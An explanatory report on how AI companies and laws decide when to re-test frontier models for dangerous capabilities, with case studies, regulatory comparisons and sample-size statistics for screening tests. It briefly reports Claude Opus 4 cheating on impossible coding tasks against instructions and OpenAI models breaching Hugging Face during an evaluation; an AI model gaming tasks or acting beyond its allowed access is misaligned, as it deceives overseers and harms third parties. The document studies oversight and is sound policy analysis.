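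OpenAI releases models more often than before because advances in reasoning let it improve them with less training. It therefore needs automated tests that can keep up, and occasional deeper studies to check that those tests are still valid. Its committee considers how robust the testing methods were as well as the scores. Google DeepMind says that the science is still developing and that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

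GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice, though it worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone involved in Anthropic's policy, expects the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. Because a company can revise a voluntary policy, the numbers in it are less binding than they look.

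These are good reasons not to use a single score to decide whether a model is dangerous, but weaker reasons not to use one to decide when to re-test it. If the hypothetical company re-tests whenever its model completes three more of the 20 screening break-ins, a badly chosen cutoff may lead to an unnecessary assessment, but experts still judge the danger. OpenAI's indicative thresholds already work roughly this way, since a high automated score informs the committee's judgement but doesn't replace it. The hypothetical company would still have to change the cutoff as its tests improved, and it could publish the old number, the new one and the reason each time.

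## How company triggers have worked in practice

AI companies publish some of the decisions they make under their re-evaluation rules, mainly in risk reports and in system cards (documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards). The examples below are from Anthropic and OpenAI and date from July 2025 to November 2026.

### Claude Opus 4.1: a numerical rule that didn't fire

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, about three months after Claude Opus 4. Its policy then required a full assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last model assessed. The policy defined this as either a fourfold rise in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky domains, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so the policy did not require a full assessment.

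Anthropic ran some tests anyway, but only automated ones. It did not run uplift studies, have experts probe the model, or ask government partners to test it before release. It also skipped tests on which earlier models had already scored too high for any improvement to show.

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
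| Creative biology score | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Second long virology task | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Best speedup of a low-level program | 73 times | 58 times |

These results support the decision not to order a full assessment. But Anthropic's threshold on the software problems was 50%, or 21 of the 42, and Opus 4.1 closed about two-fifths of the gap between Opus 4's score and that threshold. Two more updates of the same size would have brought the score above the threshold. Anthropic's rule could have caught the combined gain because it compared new models with the last fully assessed model.

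The addendum doesn't give Opus 4.1's effective compute. Outsiders can see that the scores barely moved, but they can't check how close the model came to the fourfold limit, so they have to trust the company even though the trigger is numerical.

The addendum also corrected mistakes in the published results for Opus 4. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of a set of impossible coding tasks when told not to, but the true figure was 19%. Re-running old tests on the baseline model helps catch errors like this before they distort later comparisons.

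Mowshowitz agrees in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* that there must be some threshold for a full round of testing, because running one for every tiny release would make little sense.

### ChatGPT agent: new tools and a higher risk level

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could research a question across many websites, operate a browser, run code and read a user's files. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls it a new model in the same family as o3. The weights had therefore probably changed along with the tools, so the release doesn't clearly show a scaffold raising the risk by itself.

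ChatGPT Agent was the first product that OpenAI classified as High for biological risk, Fortune (2025) reports. A model meets the High threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. It applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution because its earlier models were already "on the cusp" and several small gains could together push a model over the threshold.

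The agent didn't stand out on most of the written tests. It scored no higher than earlier models on 350 virology questions. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it scored highest among the OpenAI models compared but below the median human expert.

The clearest gains came on tasks that needed the new tools. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Ten questions is a small sample, and choosing ones that o3 usually missed favours the newer system. But SecureBio's experts also tested the agent manually and found that its ability to combine many sources would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

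The product seems to have changed while SecureBio was testing it. The agent stopped running long series of searches and calculations and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It scored below o3 on that part of the assessment. If SecureBio had run only those questions, it might have concluded that the new tools made the system worse.

OpenAI tested hacking separately and found the agent about as capable as o3, below the High threshold. OpenAI had recently switched to a harder set of hacking challenges, on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower, so it re-ran o3 and the smaller o4-mini on the new set. Without those re-runs, the agent would have looked much worse at hacking than its predecessors.

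The new classification meant that OpenAI had to rely on its safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside analysis, notes that this was the first time OpenAI's case for safety rested on safeguards and not just on what the model couldn't do. OpenAI made the same precautionary decision for GPT-5's reasoning model, released that August.

The decision may have come late. AI Lab Watch found that the agent performed similarly to o3 on OpenAI's danger tests, and o3 had been available since April. If the agent needed stronger safeguards, o3 with a good browsing scaffold might have needed them too. OpenAI's argument that small gains add up was a sensible reason to act in July, but it isn't enough to determine which release crossed the threshold.

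### Astra: a warning during development

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff had run evaluations "over the past few days", consulted experts and reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI gave no cutoff score. It acted because it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. At that level, its policy requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

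OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

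The trigger was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks because its models had breached Hugging Face during an evaluation. Astra was not involved in the breach. OpenAI then held back a large reinforcement-learning run until August 28. The public record doesn't show how much of the delay came from the Critical finding and how much came from the breach.

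OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

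OpenAI released Astra with new safeguards two days later, 27 days after the warning. The company had taken a few days to act on its first results and 25 more to confirm them. OpenAI responded quickly to its results, but it hasn't said what prompted the August tests or when it had last tested Astra's hacking ability, so it's unclear how long Astra had been this capable.

The Hugging Face breach is more troubling. Astra was the first model OpenAI classified as Critical, so the models behind the breach had not set off that trigger. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. The models may have been below the Critical threshold, which concerns attacks on well-protected systems. If so, the measurement was right, but the policy's requirement for safeguards during development took effect too late.

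### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration is a doubling in the pace of progress. The company had expected trouble measuring this kind of risk, so it had promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that that possibility was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

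The next decision came in the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above twofold.

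METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic also had less test evidence than before. Its best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning its models scored too well for the tests to measure further progress (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

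On November 5, METR published the results of a deeper investigation, for which Anthropic had provided training data, internal test scores, forecasts and staff interviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding. Capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the change. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

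In its review of the August risk report, METR suspected that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, concluding from the investigation and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed it.

Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, a judgment based partly on expected progress. That was 88 days after the August risk report and 118 days after July 15. If METR's suspicion is right, the trigger fired almost four months late.

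The decision was difficult because the range of 1.3 to 3 makes an estimate of 1.97 practically the same as 2. A rule that treats them differently will depend on small choices in the analysis, such as which models to include. Mowshowitz notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, while adding Anthropic's internal models makes a lasting acceleration much easier to see.

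Outsiders can't settle the question from the published evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain.

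Anthropic had also redefined the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new definition among the policy changes since the previous report, so the company was not answering quite the same question in February and August.

### Smaller updates in 2026

Anthropic has justified several recent releases by comparing them with its strongest model. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, when run without safeguards, was somewhat better than its predecessor on most hacking tests but did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 made a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic still tested both models for dangerous capabilities. The comparisons mainly helped it argue that the new models added little risk beyond what it had already analysed.

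When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August, it treated the new versions as High for both hacking and biology, so it didn't need to decide whether the update had moved either model past those thresholds. ChatGPT switched to the August versions while OpenAI's coding product stayed on the July ones. Both sets had the same names, which is why a change log has to identify the exact weights.

The release with the least public sign of new testing is "dots", a set of always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September. OpenAI added an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead of publishing a separate card. In the change log, it describes dots as "built on existing model and agent capabilities". The entry has no mention of new danger tests, though OpenAI may have run some.

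That explanation is reasonable for hacking, because Astra was already at OpenAI's highest threshold, but it is weaker for other dangers. An agent that runs all the time may have more memory, broader permissions and more time to work than the system OpenAI tested. ChatGPT agent had shown a year earlier that a new way of using a model could matter for biological risk even when hacking scores stayed flat. A short screening test in each domain would be better evidence than the statement that the parts already existed.

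### Numbers, judgement and delay

| Case | Basis of the decision | Did the trigger fire? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Fourfold effective compute or six months | No | Not published |
| ChatGPT agent | Judgement | Yes, as a precaution | Not published |
| Astra | Judgement | Yes, first as a precaution | A few days, then 25 to confirm |
| Anthropic's acceleration | A doubling of pace, estimated by judgement | Yes, on expected progress | 88 days after the August report |
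| Dots | Judgement, from the stated reason | No sign that it did | Not published |

A company could have applied only one of these triggers almost mechanically, and that trigger didn't fire. In the other cases, the company's handling of uncertainty mattered most. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and Astra as over the threshold because it couldn't confidently place them below it. In August, Anthropic's estimate was just under its threshold, and the company reported being below it, even though it privately thought it was plausible that it was above.

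A company writing a new rule should therefore decide in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. "Test again unless we can rule out a large gain" will fire earlier than "test again if we find a large gain", even with the same threshold and data. It will also cause more false alarms, which is acceptable if the first response is a screening test but disruptive if the first response is to stop a training run.

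None of these cases proves that a company missed a jump in capability altogether. Anthropic's acceleration decision is the most likely example of a late trigger, and ChatGPT agent is a less likely one. But we can't use these five cases to estimate how often triggers fail, because public records rarely show triggers that failed to fire. A company that wrongly decides an update is minor will usually have no test result to publish, and may never learn of its mistake.

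Companies themselves disclosed most known lapses. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the automatic filters meant to block dangerous requests about chemistry and biology. The gap was in a safeguard, not a capability test, but Anthropic took most of a year to notice it.

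Outside reviewers can find problems only in what they are allowed to see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much better access for its later investigation of acceleration, but it examined a question that Anthropic had already identified as important. To find unnoticed trigger failures, reviewers would also have to re-test some updates that a company had dismissed as minor.

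## Meeting triggers set by law and regulatory codes

Companies can revise their own policies whenever they like. The EU, California and New York have now passed laws that affect when a developer must reassess a model or publish new information about it. These laws let developers choose most of the triggers, but they add deadlines, and regulators can seek penalties from companies that ignore them.

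### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code on these risks assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

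The Act gives few details, so the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

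The Code has two levels of testing, which correspond to a screening test and a full assessment. Throughout a model's life, the company runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points it chooses. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (another name for test-time compute) or affordances. Affordances are what a model's setup allows it to do, including which tools it can use and how closely people supervise it.

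The Code doesn't give numbers for any of these. The company has to describe and justify its own trigger points in a document it sends to the AI Office. A company that based its trigger points only on training compute would have to explain why it had left out tools.

The company must do a full assessment before release, and again whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples:

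- a condition that the company had said would invalidate its case has come true
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for example through further training, new tools or more inference compute
- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss
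- new developments, such as much better testing methods, suggest that the old assessment was materially inaccurate

The last example covers better elicitation, which most company policies handle badly. If an outsider publishes a prompt that raises the hypothetical company's January model from 25 break-ins to 38, the company may have to reassess the model even though it hasn't changed it.

The first example is probably the most useful to someone writing a trigger. Each report to the AI Office has to list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case would no longer hold. The hypothetical company could write "any available scaffold or prompt takes the model past 40 of our 100 break-ins". If that happened, nobody would have to argue about whether the change was material. With a vaguer condition, such as "significant progress in scaffolding", people would still have to argue about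 whether it had been met.

If a company deliberately changes its model, it must finish the reassessment before the change reaches the market. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. Once the company has approved an updated report, it has five business days to give it to the AI Office. It can take up to 15 more business days if the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and receives an interim version.

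A reassessment before release could be slow. Samwald and colleagues say testers need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. The company can reuse any parts of the old assessment that remain valid, but it may still face a delay of several weeks, which gives it a reason to call a change immaterial.

The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the test and for weak elicitation during it. The company decides how large the margin is.

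### The six-month backstop and its exemptions

A company must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, except in three situations. Each update must be based on a full assessment.

A company can skip the next report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last one. This exemption fits a model whose weights, tools and scaffold are unchanged. Adding web search changes the affordances, so the company loses the exemption even if the model's test scores stay the same.

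The company can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a model that is about to be replaced, but the company doesn't have to withdraw the old one. If the old model no longer counts among the company's most capable after the new release, the six-month rule stops covering it. Customers can keep using it with better and better scaffolds, and only the event triggers would then require a new assessment.

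The remaining exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have been through a full assessment under the Code, or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model in detail and have no other reason to doubt its safety. For each risk, the new model then has to meet three conditions:

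- the company doesn't foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen
- the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or small gains that don't materially increase the risk
- no known difference between the models, including in their tools and safeguards, is likely to increase the risk materially

Suppose the hypothetical company makes a cheaper version of its January model that solves 20 break-ins instead of 25. If the new version has the same tools and safeguards, it probably qualifies with respect to hacking risk. If the company gives it internet access that the January model never had, the lower score isn't enough to qualify it, because the company also has to consider what that access makes possible.

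Small gains could add up under this exemption, because the Code doesn't explicitly prevent a model that qualified by comparison from becoming the reference for the next one. If eight successive models each solved two more break-ins than the one before, the number solved would rise from 25 to 41, past the company's alarm at 40. The company can avoid this by always comparing new models with the original reference.

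A model that qualifies for the exemption also doesn't need outside evaluators or a published summary of its report. But the event triggers still apply, so the company must reassess the model if something materially undermines the case for accepting its risks.

### How OpenAI and METR fill in the details

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, partly to summarise how it follows the Code. The framework names two possible triggers for light-touch tests: the release of an updated model, and reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. It says OpenAI "may from time to time" run these tests, whereas the Code requires them.

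OpenAI's rules for updating reports are also looser than the Code's in several places.

| | EU Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Send an updated report, unless exempt | Decide whether to update the report |
| Exemption for an unchanged model | Capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not materially changed |
| Examples of what can change capability | Further training, new tools, more inference compute | Further training |
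| Changes in how systems use the model | Any material change | Changes that materially increase risk |

A new tool that doesn't raise test scores would end the exemption under the Code but not under OpenAI's wording. These differences may matter less because OpenAI describes the document as a public summary, and the full version could be stricter. OpenAI also accepts responsibility for complying with the Code itself.

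METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers, and its triggers are much more specific. During development, the developer runs light tests:

- at every doubling of effective compute
- after each phase of post-training
- before giving more teams access to the model
- before giving it new tools or other abilities
- before using it for significant internal operations
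- when it shows new capabilities on benchmarks

Most of these triggers are easy to check. An auditor can find out when a model first got internet access and whether it was tested before then. A doubling of effective compute is harder to verify because developers disagree about how to measure it.

METR says the template isn't its recommendation and may not fully comply with the law. The template also leaves a blank where the developer should justify its triggers. The list applies "during development", which is the main gap for a model already in service. After release, the template requires a full assessment for any material change in capabilities, configuration or affordances, but it doesn't specify which events should make the developer check for such a change. A company that copies the list should apply it after release too.

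An older version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based on an earlier draft of the Code, usefully builds the safety buffer into each test. At every milestone, the developer considers whether the model could foreseeably reach a higher level of risk before the next assessment. If so, the developer prepares safeguards in advance and, if necessary, pauses development.

### When someone else modifies the model

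The duties described so far fall on the original developer. A company that modifies another company's model may become a "provider", the AI Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

If the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the limit is a third of that, or 2 × 10^25. A fine-tune that uses 1% of the original compute takes 6 × 10^23 operations, about one thirty-third of the limit. If the original model counts as having systemic risk and the company modifying it can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is instead a third of the Act's 10^25 threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24, one-sixth of the limit in this example.

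A company that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the limit has to notify the European Commission and assess the modified model's risks. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below the limit, which it set high to avoid burdening developers who build on existing models.

The limit would miss some large gains. DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning run for R1-Zero, for example, made the model much better at mathematics using about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. If a different company had done that run, it would not have become the provider. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed a method based on changes in a model's behaviour, which might catch such cases.

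The original developer can't use the one-third rule to avoid re-testing its own updates. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pretraining begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the duty to assess its risks continues throughout. The one-third rule is also only guidance, which the Commission will base its enforcement on, but the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on the Act's meaning.

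### Changes planned in advance

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a power grid. These rules cover the whole system, including its scaffold and tools, and don't use a compute threshold. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must complete a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

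If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider described in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. For example, a hiring tool might adjust its rankings as it receives feedback, within limits that the provider has documented and tested.

The EU has postponed these rules until December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, systems already in service on those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

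The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a more developed version of this idea for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan describing the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as they pass the agreed tests. For example, a company whose software finds tumours on scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and commit to releasing the update only if it still finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed test set. Using the software to look for a different disease would fall outside the plan.

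An AI developer could do the same with scaffolds. The hypothetical company could agree with a regulator that it may release a new scaffold without a full assessment if the model solves no more than 8 of the 20 screening break-ins with it. The pass mark is a maximum because the danger comes from the model getting better, while the FDA mostly worries about a device getting worse. No such arrangement covers frontier models today, and one would work only for changes that the screening test can measure.

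### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer trains a model that used 9.5 × 10^25 operations for another 10^25, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^26 and the law starts to apply.

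A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

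SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could choose a rise in test scores, a new tool or an amount of extra training as its trigger.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is also its framework under SB 53, but it has no separate test for whether a model has been substantially modified. Its rule for updating reports applies only to models covered by the EU Act. The closest it comes to a test is its two triggers for light-touch evaluations, which depend on the release of an "updated model" or a material change in risk, and it defines neither term. A reader couldn't predict from the framework whether a particular update would lead to a new report in California.

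The law also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with the reasons, within 30 days. They must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. None of these rules requires a new capability test on a fixed date.

The 10^26 threshold may exclude many current models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. SB 53 may therefore not require transparency reports for them, although Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of them.

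New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's SB 53 closely. Like SB 53, the amended Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Both laws are weak triggers for re-evaluation because the developer decides which modifications are substantial.

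### One stronger scaffold under each rule

Suppose the hypothetical company is large enough for all these laws to apply. It adds a better scaffold to its January model without retraining it, and the model's break-ins rise from 25 to 45.

| Rule | Does the new scaffold trigger anything? |
|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, probably a full assessment before release |
| OpenAI's framework | Probably, if staff judge that the risk has materially increased |
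| METR's template | Yes, a full assessment, because the change is material |
| EU one-third rule | No, because the scaffold uses no training compute |
| EU high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Only if the model is part of a high-risk system and the change is a substantial modification |
| SB 53 | A new transparency report, if the company's own definition covers scaffolds |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 |
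| FDA plan | Only for a medical device, where the company needs a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and the plan doesn't cover it |

The Code gives the clearest answer. It treats a model with different tools as a version of the same model, and lists new tools as a possible material change. It also requires the scaffolds in the original tests to match those the company plans to use, or those people already use with similar models. If the January testers had used an equally good scaffold, the model would have scored near 45, and the new product wouldn't need another assessment.

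But the company knows the score is 45 only because it reran the break-ins. If it had defined its light-touch trigger points by training compute alone, nothing would have prompted that test, and staff could have released the scaffold believing that nothing material had changed. The company should therefore include scaffolds and tools among its trigger points, even though the Code doesn't strictly require it.

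If a customer builds the scaffold, the developer has not made a deliberate change, so the Code allows it a reasonable time to reassess the model after it finds out. It may not find out for months. The AI Office has suggested that developers analyse how people use their models after release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). SB 53 is weaker here because its reporting duty begins when the developer releases a modified model, and in this case the developer has not released one.

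If the scaffold is the company's own, the company can broaden its obligations under SB 53 by defining "substantially modified" to include any change that triggers a full assessment under the Code. A jump from 25 to 45 would then require both the assessment and a public summary of it. The definition would also be public, so outsiders could check whether the company had followed it.

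## Testing whether capability has moved

Company policies and the EU Code both depend on whether a model has changed materially since its last full assessment. A screening test should determine this with little work. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can finish comparisons based on automated benchmarks within days, while closer testing of a model near a threshold can take a couple of weeks. The shorter test is useful only if it can distinguish a real gain from luck, which for small gains requires more tasks than many expert-written suites contain.

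### Running the screen

The company first chooses tasks on which scores should rise with the dangerous capability. For hacking, it can use short break-ins that need the same skills as long ones. The most informative tasks are those the old version sometimes solves, plus a few it fails. The Forum suggests giving partial credit on hard tasks, which can reveal progress before a model finishes any of them.

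Next, the company freezes the baseline by keeping the old weights, scaffold, prompts, tools, token limit and grading software. It reruns the old version instead of copying its score from an earlier report, because published scores are a poor substitute. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 100,000 reported results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. Even within one laboratory, randomness in a model's answers can move a score by 1 to 3 points between runs, according to earlier research cited by Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*.

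The company then runs both versions on the same tasks, changing only what it wants to test. It should mix the runs so that a server fault affects both versions equally. It subtracts the old score from the new one and calculates a range of plausible values for the true difference. If the difference exceeds a threshold it set in advance, the company orders a full assessment.

The Forum says many developers set such a size, and some apply it regardless of how far the model seems from a dangerous level. It also warns that a benchmark can miss a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, so changes that add one still go straight to a full assessment.

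### How many tasks it takes

Suppose a model solves 60% of an automated suite, and the company wants to notice if a new version would solve 65%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of catching the rise if it is real. (Statisticians call the second figure the test's power.) The number of tasks needed is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × V / d²

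The 1.645 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The rise to detect, d, is 0.05. V measures how much the difference between the two versions' results varies from task to task.

If the two versions' results are independent, because the company gave each version different tasks, V is the sum of their separate variances:

V = 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.4675

That gives n ≈ 1,160 tasks per version. Because d is squared, detecting a rise half as large would require four times as many tasks.

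Giving both versions the same tasks reduces noise in the comparison, because tasks that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, V falls to 0.234 and the company needs only about 580 tasks. At a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for a light update, it needs about 230. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this reduction in noise "free", since the company only has to compare results task by task instead of in total.

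Only the tasks on which the two versions get different results show which one is better. In the 580-task example, the versions would get the same result on about 440 tasks. The new version would solve roughly 83 that the old one failed, and fail 54 that the old one solved. The standard test for such a split is McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends for comparing two models on the same items.

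A suite of 50 expert-written tasks is far too small to detect a 5-point rise. That rise is only 2.5 tasks, and with paired results, chance alone typically moves the difference by 3 or 4 tasks in either direction.

| | Separate tasks | Same tasks, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks needed to detect a rise from 60% to 65% | 1,160 | 580 |
| Chance of detecting that rise with 50 tasks | 13% | 18% |
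| Smallest rise that 50 tasks would detect 80% of the time | 22 points | 16 points |

Running the 50 tasks many times averages out the luck in individual attempts, so it can show whether the model has improved at those tasks. But the 50 tasks may not represent hacking as a whole, so running them 12 times isn't equivalent to running 600 different tasks. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, treats repeated answers to one question as a cluster, because counting them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

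The chat assistant scored 9 out of 20 on the biology screen at baseline, and the cutoff had to be somewhere between 10 and 15. If the new tool makes no difference, any change in a problem's result is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. If four results change, the chance that all are gains is therefore 1 in 16, and if five change, it is 1 in 32. At the usual 5% significance level, the cutoff is 14, provided the assistant still solves every problem it solved before.

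A lower cutoff catches more real gains but also causes more false alarms. Suppose the company escalates whenever its software-writing model solves three more of the 20 screening break-ins, starting from 5. With a correlation of 0.5, this would happen by chance about 9% of the time. But if the model had truly improved to 8 out of 20, equivalent to the alarm level of 40 out of 100, the screen would miss the improvement about four times in ten. Twenty tasks are enough to detect a large gain, but they can't reliably show that a model is still below the alarm level.

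The usual error rates, a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real rise, also suit scientific papers better than safety screens. A company that would rather run an unnecessary assessment than miss a gain can swap them, accepting a 20% chance of a false alarm to cut the chance of a miss to 5%. The formula gives the same number of tasks either way.

The lack of a significant rise also doesn't show that nothing has changed. If both versions solve 25 of the company's 100 break-in tasks, and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the new version could still plausibly be 7 points better, almost half the rise needed to trigger the alarm. The company can rule out a large gain only if the whole plausible range for the gain lies below the preset size.

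*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents a test that makes this distinction. It classifies an update as an improvement, a decline or a negligible change, and chooses negligible only after ruling out a change larger than a set tolerance. An AI judge makes a first guess at the grade for every answer, then people grade answers one at a time until the evidence is clear. With a tolerance of 5 points, the test needed between 23 and 1,535 human grades in simulations. The low figures came from updates that left most answers unchanged and from very accurate judges. The method could save a lot of work on biology questions that only specialists can grade, but not on break-ins, which software can grade automatically.

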